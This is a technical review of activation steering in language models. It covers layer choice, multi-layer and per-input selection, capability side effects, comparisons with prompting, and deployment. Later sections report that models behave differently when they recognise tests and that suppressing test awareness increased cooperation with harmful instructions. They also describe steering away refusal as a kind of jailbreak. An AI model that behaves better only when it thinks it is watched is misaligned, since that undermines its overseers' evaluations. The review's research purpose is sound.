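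Both criteria use the average effect within each dataset, which can hide inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction. Azizi and colleagues suggest choosing the layer with the lowest share of such inputs, called the anti-steer rate, on a small validation set. In a transfer test, a researcher could fill the table with that rate instead of the average effect.

### What the test costs

A run tests one layer at one strength on one dataset. A full sweep of 32 layers and five strengths takes 160 runs, so three datasets take 480. The rotation adds very little because each round reuses the same sweeps. Scoring every layer once on separate test prompts adds 96 runs, and testing ten random directions at the frozen layer adds 30. The total is about 600 runs, or 60,000 steered answers at 100 prompts per run. If the answers are free text, a judge must grade all of them.

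A coarser search takes fewer runs. Steering at every fourth layer takes 40 runs per dataset, and trying the three layers on each side of the best one takes 30 more, so three datasets take 210 runs instead of 480. This search can miss a narrow peak between the layers tested first. Shortlisting three layers by $d'$ reduces the number of runs further, cutting Hundia and colleagues' sweep from 110 to 15. However, each dataset may produce a different shortlist, and comparing layers across datasets requires steering on every dataset at every layer shortlisted for any of them.

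## Steering several layers, or a different layer for each input

If a transfer test shows that no single layer works well on every dataset, a researcher can steer several layers at once or choose a layer for each input. Steering several layers makes the steering strength harder to set and can ruin the generated text. Choosing a layer for each input requires a trained selector, which may also fail on new data.

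### How vectors at several layers combine

For small pushes, the effects add up. If a researcher adds $\alpha_l v_l$ at every layer in a set $S$, the logit of token $a$ minus the logit of token $b$ changes by about

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{l \in S} \alpha_l\,(u_a - u_b)^\top J_l\, v_l.$$

Layers whose terms have the same sign reinforce each other, and layers whose terms have opposite signs partly cancel. With larger pushes the sum is no longer accurate, because the later layer $m$ receives an activation that the vector at layer $l$ has already changed:

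$$h_m \rightarrow f_{l\to m}(h_l + \alpha_l v_l) + \alpha_m v_m,$$

where $f_{l\to m}$ is the computation between the two layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers fit $v_m$ on unsteered activations. Once an earlier vector has shifted those activations, $v_m$ may no longer point towards the intended trait.

The strength needs rescaling too. Suppose that $K$ vectors of length one each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the others, and that the layers between them pass each vector on unchanged. Their sum then has length $\sqrt{K + K(K-1)c}$, which is $\sqrt{K}$ for perpendicular vectors and $K$ for parallel ones. Dividing every strength by $\sqrt{K}$ keeps the total push constant only if the vectors are perpendicular. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and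 Wicaksono, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.65 between the vectors at L13 to L19 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. At that value, three layers at the reduced strength push about 1.5 times as hard as one layer, and five push about 1.9 times as hard.

The right strength also varies with depth. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers, while 5 worked best around L20. The single strength that Nguyen and colleagues use may therefore be too high at some of TopoSteer's layers and too low at others. Another option is to keep the strength fixed and change the number of layers. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), raising the scaling factor soon had little further effect on the activations, while steering more layers changed them gradually. The paper measured this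 in activations, though, and the text could change less smoothly.

Steering every layer would avoid having to choose, but *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that whether this helps depends on the model. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared single-layer and multi-layer steering with difference-of-means vectors on four tasks in two models. They counted a result only if the unwanted behaviour fell by at least 0.02 and perplexity stayed below 1.5 times its normal level. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and broken text scores high.) Neither method met both conditions in three of the eight cases. Steering several layers did better in four of the other five.

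Saadatinia and colleagues blame the failures on vectors that point in inconsistent directions across layers. Their method uses sparse autoencoder features that are active together in successive layers and whose directions agree. It met the criteria in all eight cases, although in five of them some other method reduced the behaviour more.

Trying every combination of layers soon becomes impractical. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, 35,960 sets of four and 201,376 sets of five, and each set may need to be tested at several steering strengths.

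### The best layer for each input

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how much a researcher loses by using the same layer for every input. They used the same two models as Tan and colleagues and 13 of the same multiple-choice datasets, with 1,000 questions each. For every question, they steered at each layer and found the one with the highest steerability (the slope of the logit difference against the steering strength). They compared this with using a single layer for the whole dataset, the one with the highest average steerability.

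Steering at the best layer for each question, rather than at one fixed layer, raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama 2 7B Chat and 86% in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

This is an oracle experiment because it picks the layer using the correct answer, which nobody has when the model is in use. As in a layer sweep, the highest of 32 scores can also be well above average by chance. If all 32 layers were equally good on average, and each question's steerability varied independently from layer to layer with a spread of 27% of that average, the best layer would beat the average by about 55%, even if it were impossible to predict the best layer from the question. The oracle result shows that a layer's effect varies between inputs, but a method can use that variation only if it is predictable.

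Gadgil and colleagues also construct a toy model with four tokens to prove that the best layer can depend on the input. For two of the tokens, the behaviour score is 1 without steering. Steering at layer 1 changes the score to 3 for the first token and 0 for the second, while steering at layer 2 changes it to 0 for the first and 6 for the second. The example only works if the behaviour isn't a linear function of the logits, because otherwise layer 2 would always be better in this model.

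### Predicting the layer without the answer

In the usable version of the method in *Where to Steer*, a separate OpenAI model embeds the prompt, and a small network uses the embedding to predict the best layer to steer. Gadgil and colleagues trained one predictor for each behaviour on 40% of that behaviour's questions, validated it on 10% and tested it on the other 50%.

| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain | Oracle gain |
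|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The predictor therefore achieves roughly a third of the oracle's gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. These fractions are approximate because the oracle percentages may average over questions differently. The share of questions that steering moved in the right direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

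A predictor can be useful without finding the best layer for each input. An input's second-best and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, but the fourth-best didn't. So Gadgil and colleagues made the training labels less erratic by replacing each question's best layer with whichever of its top two or three layers was most often the best across the dataset. The gain over the fixed layer rose to as much as 22% in Llama and 17% in Qwen.

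Changing the vector for each input helped more than changing the layer. Learn to Steer, which predicts a separate vector for each prompt, reached 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen at a fixed layer. Adding the layer predictor raised these to 2.363 and 2.071.

Those gains disappeared when Gadgil and colleagues steered the two highest-ranked layers instead of one. Learn to Steer fell to 1.192 in Llama and 1.146 in Qwen, while difference-of-means vectors improved to 1.746 and 2.094. The interference described above may affect the predicted vectors more, since the network learned them from unsteered activations.

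The selector doesn't save any steering runs either, because training it requires the result at every layer for every training question. Collecting those results took 7 hours per behaviour in Llama and 11 in Qwen, and training the network then took less than a second.

It is also unclear what the selector learns. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often push the model towards answering "yes" or a particular letter, as well as towards the concept. If that push differs between layers, the selector could use one layer for questions whose matching answer is "yes" and another for the rest. This would raise its score even if neither layer steered the concept any better. The results for a larger model, Qwen3 32B, fit this explanation. Steering at the fixed layer moved only 52% of questions the right way, about what a constant push towards one answer would produce. With the selector, this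 rose to 78%, and average steerability rose from 0.229 to 0.985.

Gadgil and colleagues also tested longer answers, where no single letter or "yes" decides the score. For safety in Llama, average steerability rose from −0.045 to 0.857, but the share of prompts that moved the right way rose only from 48% to 56%. The score adds up changes over all the tokens in an answer, so a few large changes can dominate the average. (For truthfulness, the published averages for difference-of-means vectors are identical in the two models, which is probably a copying error.)

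### Several layers for each input

Nelwan and Wicaksono combine the two approaches by choosing up to five layers separately for each prompt. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B on yes-or-no questions about six traits, including conscientiousness and the desire to create allies.

Their oracle steers all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question and keeps the set that most raises the probability of the matching answer. Their greedy method steers each of the 32 layers on its own and picks the three with the largest effects. Both methods need the matching answer to choose layers. The averages below come from their results for each trait and show the rise in the matching answer's probability, in percentage points. They exclude questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%.

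| Three layers chosen by | Needs the answer at test time? | Llama 3 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, for each input | Yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Greedy method, for each input | Yes | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Trained ranker, for each input | No | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best average effects, fixed | Yes | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| LayerNavigator, fixed | No | 20.1 | 0.6 |

The greedy method gets most of the oracle's gain with 32 steered runs instead of 4,960. Nelwan and Wicaksono say this is because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and can replace one another. They also report a synergy between two layers of only a few thousandths in probability. Synergy usually means the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, so a value that small suggests the effects nearly add. If they added exactly, the layers with the largest separate effects would always form the best set.

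A third layer was often unnecessary. In 33% of the oracle's choices for Llama and 61% for Aya, one of the three layers was L0, L1 or L2, where steering had almost no effect.

Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to predict the greedy ranking from an embedding of the prompt, so that the answer isn't needed. On average across traits, it recovered 93% of the oracle's gain in Llama and 65% in Aya. In Aya it did only slightly better than the fixed set, and some traits had very few questions left for testing (as few as eight).

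Nelwan and Wicaksono say that the fixed set of layers with the best separate average effects shows the most any fixed set could achieve, but in their own results LayerNavigator's fixed set did better on three of the six traits in Llama. Choosing layers this way can also produce a set that steers too strongly. On phenomenal consciousness, the matching answer got 81.7% without steering, 89.2% with the rule's best layer steered, and 73.6% with its three best layers steered together. The oracle had already tested every set of three layers on every question, so averaging each set's results would identify the best fixed set of three, a fairer comparison for the ranker.

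They also ran a control that steered each question at the layers the oracle had picked for a different question with the same answer. Each question's own layers did better for every trait in both models, but this was guaranteed because the oracle had chosen the best of all possible sets for that question. The ranker's success is better evidence that the prompt contains useful information about which layers to steer.

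### When more layers break the text

The full method chooses how many layers to steer for each prompt, rather than always steering three. A classifier predicts from the prompt whether the matching answer is "yes" or "no". The method then adds layers in the ranker's order, checks the probability of the predicted answer after each one, and stops when that probability no longer rises. It also stops if the combined probability of "yes" and "no" falls too far, a sign that the model is no longer answering the question. It steered an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya.

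The classifier was wrong on only 3.4% of test questions, so for yes-or-no questions a researcher could output the classifier's guess instead of steering. Steering would be worthwhile if it also changed longer answers, but Nelwan and Wicaksono acknowledge that they didn't test whether it makes free text match the trait better.

They did check whether free text stayed readable, by asking the model to explain its answer and measuring the explanation's perplexity. Across all the ways of choosing layers, they counted 942 cases in which steering raised perplexity by more than 100 points. Of these, 915 came from steering the trait "desire to create allies" in Llama at full strength in every steered layer, with 30 cases for three layers, 261 for four and 624 for five. No other combination of trait, model and strength had more than 17 cases, so a researcher who tested only the other traits might have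 missed the problem.

Versions that stopped adding layers in this way had one such case each. For Llama, stopping early also raised perplexity less than always steering three layers did (by 5.6 on average, compared with 9.4) and kept nearly all of the gain.

For some inputs, no choice of layers corrected the model's answer. The unsteered model strongly preferred the wrong answer on 206 questions, and on 155 of these the steered model still preferred it under every method, including the oracle.

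### Varying the strength at each layer

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, keep a vector at every layer but change how strongly each one acts on each token. With an ordinary steering vector, their method is

$$h_l \rightarrow h_l + g_l(h_l)\,\alpha v_l, \qquad g_l(h_l) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_l \cdot h_l + b_l).$$

The gate $g_l$ is a probe that estimates the probability that the activation comes from text with the unwanted behaviour. A value near 0 leaves the activation almost unchanged, and a value near 1 applies almost the full vector. Each gate is trained on unsteered activations, so steering at earlier layers could make its estimates less accurate. But if that steering has already moved a token's activation away from the unwanted behaviour, the gate's value should fall and later layers should steer less. Training the gates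 inside the steered model gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that training them on unsteered activations did little harm in these tests.

The gates still depend on how accurate each layer's probe is. If a probe is uninformative, its output stays near 0.5, and the gate applies about half the steering strength to every token. A researcher can switch off steering at layers where the probe's accuracy is low. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found no benefit from this for toxicity, but they used an accuracy cut-off of 75% when steering a model away from the subject of bananas. A probe whose confident predictions were reversed on new data would be more harmful than an uninformative one, because it would steer harmless text and leave toxic text alone.

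### Whether the selectors work on new datasets

Only Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their selector on a separate dataset. They trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, then measured toxicity on TET, a set of prompts written to provoke toxic answers. They compared the methods at steering strengths that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives toxicity scores in per cent, and lower is better.

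| Model | No steering | Same strength everywhere | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

The gates transferred well enough to help in all three models. However, both datasets involved the same behaviour, and the researchers chose the overall strength using the TET results, so not every setting was fixed before the test. They also didn't retrain the gates on TET to see how much that would improve the results.

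Gadgil and colleagues describe one of their tests as out-of-distribution, but it uses the same behaviours and question sets. They trained the predictor on the original prompts and tested it after adding a sentence for or against the behaviour. The predicted layers still beat the fixed layer by 14% to 47% in Llama and 12% to 29% in Qwen. The predictor therefore still works when the prompt is changed in this way, but that is a much smaller change than a new dataset.

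Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a separate ranker for each combination of trait, model and strength schedule, and state that they did not test transfer to new traits, tasks or models. Their figures of 93% and 65% therefore apply only to new questions about a trait the ranker was trained on.

A researcher could run a stricter test by training one predictor on 12 of Gadgil and colleagues' 13 datasets and applying it to the last, as in the rotation described earlier, then comparing it with the layer that works best on average across the same 12. The predictor might do poorly, because Gadgil and colleagues chose an embedding that separates the behaviours clearly, and prompts about a new behaviour could be unlike anything in its training data. They also remove from each predictor's options every layer that was never the best for a training question, and acknowledge that this could hurt performance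 on new data. For one behaviour in Llama, this left the predictor only 17 of the 32 layers to choose from.

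## What layer choice means for steering as a way to control models

A developer who wants to control a deployed model by steering has to choose the layer before knowing what users will ask. The steering must then work as intended on unfamiliar inputs, rarely push the output the wrong way, and leave the model's other abilities and behaviours mostly intact. The developer also needs a way to notice when it fails.

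A badly chosen layer can undermine steering as a way to control a model. If the direction at that layer tracks a cue specific to the dataset, the effect may disappear or reverse on new inputs. If the layer responds weakly, the developer has to raise the steering strength, which also disturbs the model's other behavior. Even at layer 26, which was chosen by a sweep, steering with the honesty vector somewhat reduced the model's general capability. A failure can also go unnoticed, because a probe just after the steered layer will detect the concept whether or not the output changes.

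### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to steering is prompting, or telling the model what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two tasks. In the detection task, a method has to recognise whether a passage contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, the method has to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction.

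AxBench used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. These layers had public sparse autoencoders and were not chosen by a sweep. The autoencoders' feature labels supplied 500 concepts per layer, each with 144 training examples. For each concept, AxBench tried the steering methods at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and there was no strength to tune.

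A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

| Method | 2B, L10 | 2B, L20 | 9B, L20 | 9B, L31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
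| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting beat every steering method at every layer, and ordinary difference-of-means vectors did far worse than prompting. Probe directions steered even less well, although they detected concepts about as accurately as difference-of-means vectors did (average AUROC was 0.940 for probes and 0.942 for difference of means).

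The layer mattered much more for steering than for detection. Between L10 and L20 of the smaller model, the difference of means kept about the same detection score (0.948 and 0.946) but lost 40% of its steering score. Between L20 and L31 of the larger model, its detection score fell slightly, from 0.955 to 0.921, and its steering score fell by half. Someone who looked only at the detection scores would have had little warning of these losses. Each layer had its own list of concepts, but the losses were probably due to the layer rather than to harder concepts, because prompting, which doesn't use a layer, scored almost the same on both lists for each model.

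### What newer methods have scored

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, which has the best later result. FLAS replaces the fixed vector with a trained network that takes a description of the concept and the current activation as input, then moves the activation in three small steps. Jin and colleagues steered at layer 20 with the same strength for every concept. They compared FLAS with published scores for other methods, including HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description.

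| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS clearly beats prompting in the smaller model, but its lead on new concepts in the larger model is only 0.022. It also gives up much of steering's advantage of needing few trained parameters and little data. Its network for the smaller model has 97.6 million trained parameters, and in tests with different amounts of data it overtook prompting only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

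FLAS seems less sensitive to the choice of layer than a difference of means is. On new concepts in the smaller model, it scored 1.044 at L10, 0.946 at L15 and 1.015 at L20. The dip at L15 is statistically significant across concepts, but that test doesn't account for variation between training runs, so a slightly unlucky run could have produced it.

These scores measure relevance and fluency but no other side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured more of them, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and used L20 in both Gemma models for every method that steers one layer. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects, averaged over eleven measures. That average weights every measure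 equally, so a developer who cared mainly about one of them could rank the methods differently.

Yang and colleagues also trained on English and tested the same settings on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B. Gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The last column is the share of the gain in overall score that remains outside English.

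| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| PSR, L20 only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 82% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

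PSR learns a direction and a gate that varies the strength from token to token. With the difference of means, the concept appeared as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the answers drifted much further from the question, so a test of transfer has to measure more than the target concept. FLAS instead lost more than half of its concept gain. The comparison may be unfair to FLAS, because Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts, far fewer than Jin and colleagues found it needed to beat prompting on new concepts.

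### Whether a fixed layer understates steering

These comparisons may understate how well steering can work, because they fix the layer. L20 is about four-fifths of the way through Gemma 2 2B but only halfway through the 9B model, and the later studies kept it largely to match earlier work. Earlier layers have done better in sweeps on Gemma 2 2B, where Tan and colleagues found L14 best and Xu found L9 best for the instruction-tuned version. PSR also did much better when it steered every layer than when it steered only L20, with a larger concept gain and a fluency loss of 0.07 instead of 0.38. That comparison doesn't test whether a better single layer would have done as well.

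The layer is unlikely to explain the whole gap for simple vectors, though. To match prompting, the difference of means would need more than double its L10 score, and more than triple its score at L20 of the larger model, which is near the middle of the network.

Choosing the best layer for each concept would give steering an unfair advantage over prompting. AxBench already tunes the steering strength for each concept, while prompting gets one attempt. Adding all 26 layers of the smaller model would raise the number of settings from 14 to 364. Testing each setting on five instructions would take 1,820 graded answers per concept, or 910,000 for 500 concepts, and with so few instructions, which setting scored best would depend heavily on chance. A fair comparison would allow prompting the same number of graded answers, enough to try hundreds of differently worded prompts.

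The right comparison depends on how steering will be used. A developer who wants one behaviour in every reply, such as refusing to help with weapons, can sweep the layers carefully because one sweep serves every reply. If users choose the concepts, the developer can't sweep the layers for each request, so a fixed layer is the realistic test. A sensible compromise would be to choose one layer per model using some concepts and test it on others.

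### How much capability the effect costs

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how far a researcher can push a behaviour before other abilities suffer. The experiment covers seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors. It separates the choice of layer, the choice of strength and the final test:

1. Build a vector at every layer from one part of the data.
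2. On a validation set, steer at every layer with strengths of −1 and +1, and find the layer with the largest difference between the two.
3. Search the nine layers centred on it, at strengths from −2 to 2. Keep the layer with the largest sum of two gains, the best one from steering towards the behaviour and the best one from steering away from it.
4. At that layer, pick the strength with the largest gain that keeps the loss on three capability benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
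5. Freeze the layer and the strength, and test both the behaviour and the capabilities on new questions.

The best layers fell in a narrow band in each model. In the three models with 32 layers, the band was L11 to L13 for Llama 2, L12 to L16 for Llama 3.1 and L13 to L15 for Mistral. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, it was L17 to L19. The best layer within each band depended on the behaviour. For survival instinct, the chosen layer was L11 in Llama 2, L13 in Llama 3.1, L15 in Mistral and L19 in Qwen2.5.

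The behavioural gains were nearly as large on new questions. Across 109 frozen settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

Capability was the harder test. Raj tried 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction at each budget. With a budget of 1 point, only 24 combinations had a usable strength, and 9 of those passed both final tests. With 3 points, 55 had a usable strength and 40 passed. With 5 points, all 56 had one and 43 passed.

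Raj acknowledges that the poor result at 1 point partly reflects uncertainty. A setting passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval stays within the budget. On 1,500 questions, a vector that changes about one answer in twenty, half for the better and half for the worse, is near the limit even though it doesn't lower accuracy.

Steering within the budget still harmed abilities that the budget did not cover. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so just 14 of the 56 losses were individually clear.

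Free-text answers were less predictable than multiple-choice answers. A judge who didn't know which answers were steered scored each behaviour from 0 to 4, again at the 3-point settings.

| Behaviour | Layer in Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12, 16, 13, 18 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 13, 13, 13, 18 | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
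| Hallucination | 13, 13, 13, 18 | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in both directions. Steering away from hallucination seems to have slightly increased it. Llama 3.1 also failed to finish 7 of 24 answers within 4,096 tokens when steered away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj left those prompts out, so the scores in the table omit the worst failures.

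Transfer to new subjects was uneven as well. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and used them on political questions, the gain from steering Llama 3.1 away from sycophancy fell from 26.4 points to 7.0. In Mistral, the gain went from 3.7 points to −2.6, a small reversal that could be due to chance, since there were 16 such tests. Hallucination vectors did better, working as intended in seven of eight tests on TruthfulQA. We can't tell from the sycophancy results whether a layer transfers between subjects, because Raj had chosen the layer using questions from both.

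The procedure also chooses the layer before measuring capability, so it would miss a neighbouring layer with a slightly smaller gain and much less damage. Raj's measurements suggest that this matters. When every vector had the same length relative to the activations, steering one behaviour about 42% of the way through the network changed the others by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths tested. In the three 32-layer models, 15 of the 21 chosen layers were L13, which is at that depth. At layers where added vectors have a strong effect, their unwanted effects are probably stronger too, so a sweep that measures only the target behaviour will tend to pick layers with large side effects.

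### Changes in other behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects across nine areas of safety, using 18 datasets. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then tested the other areas. Removing refusal is a kind of jailbreak, and they included it to see what else changes when a model's safeguards fail.

For each of five methods, one study searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, along with the strength where the method has one. It discarded any setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1, and kept the remaining setting that worked best on validation data.

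Their measure of side effects is

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target area. Squaring means that an improvement counts the same as a loss, so the number measures unpredictability rather than harm.

Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed the larger changes in other behaviours. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking, changed the most, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved models' political answers by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

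Without the filter on ordinary instructions, steering often worked better on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement more than doubled in many cases. The filter applies to layer and strength together, so the results don't show how much of the entanglement came from a poor layer and how much from too much strength.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts the vector was meant for. On refusal, this kept the stronger effect, and entanglement was about as low as with the filter. It worked badly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions for this check to separate them.

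Knowing about such side effects before steering would help. Raj found that vectors pointing in similar directions tended to affect each other's behaviours in similar ways, but the correlation was only 0.29, and similarity hardly predicted the size of the effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) instead combines probes with a learned model of how a change spreads to predict interactions among 67 behaviours in three models, using only unsteered runs.

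### How developers steer models during safety tests

Developers already steer models for a different purpose, to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Prompting can't easily settle this, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it suspicious. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

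Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations and with contrast pairs, such as texts introduced as fictional or as real. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this made the model say less often that it was being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated several kinds of test under steering, including automated audits of the model's behaviour, tests for deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge.

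Steering Opus 4.6 to suppress its test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperating with harmful instructions, and changed little else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two explanations. The first is that the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than the tests suggest. The second is that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, so suppressing the question removes a safeguard that the model would still have in real use. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering test awareness can change how readily models comply with harmful requests.

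The layer matters for interpreting these results. Mowshowitz reports that the steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, but had much less effect on unspoken awareness of being tested. A vector added at a late layer could produce that pattern by making words such as "test" less likely after the awareness has already affected the model's choice of action. The usual check is to count how often the model mentions a test, so the steering would appear to have worked. If behaviour stayed the same, the auditors couldn't tell whether awareness has no effect on behaviour or the steering had failed to reduce it.

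*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model. A feature's direction belongs to the layer where the autoencoder was trained, so the choice of layer also determines where a researcher can steer with that feature. Two-thirds is a reasonable depth for some concepts but much later than the best layer for honesty in Llama. Anthropic used gradients to find which features affect the output. Unlike a probe, a gradient estimates how much a small change affects the output, but only at that layer and not for large changes.

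*Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises the further problem that the model may notice the steering, and auditors can't easily tell whether noticing it changed the model's behaviour.

### Supervised audits and unattended use

These problems are manageable in a supervised audit. The auditors have one model with fixed weights and a known set of scenarios, and they can read the transcripts. They can and should run a sweep for each new model, since the best layer differs between models. They can also repeat the audit at several layers and with random vectors. If misbehaviour increases when they steer awareness at each of four layers, but not with random vectors, the conclusion doesn't depend on having found the best layer. If it increases at only one layer, they should investigate further before drawing a conclusion. A mistake can seriously distort the estimate of risk, but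 no user receives the steered output.

Unattended use removes most of these protections, because the developer has to fix the layer, vector and strength in advance and then apply them to requests in any language, format or subject. Methods that choose a layer for each input haven't yet been shown to avoid this problem, since researchers have mostly tested them on prompts like those they were trained on.

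Failures are also harder to see, because detecting anti-steering requires comparing the steered answer with the unsteered one, which a deployed system normally never produces. Generating both answers would roughly double the computation, and a grader would still have to assess the difference. Even the 3% rate on Braun and colleagues' best dataset would mean 30,000 anti-steered replies in every million.

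For now, the evidence supports steering more as a way to investigate a model than as a safeguard. Deploying it would be easier to defend if the developer limited it to one behaviour in one product, tested the layer on several datasets that resemble real requests, and compared a sample of steered replies with unsteered ones. Even then, the developer would need to show that adding steering improves on a well-written prompt alone.
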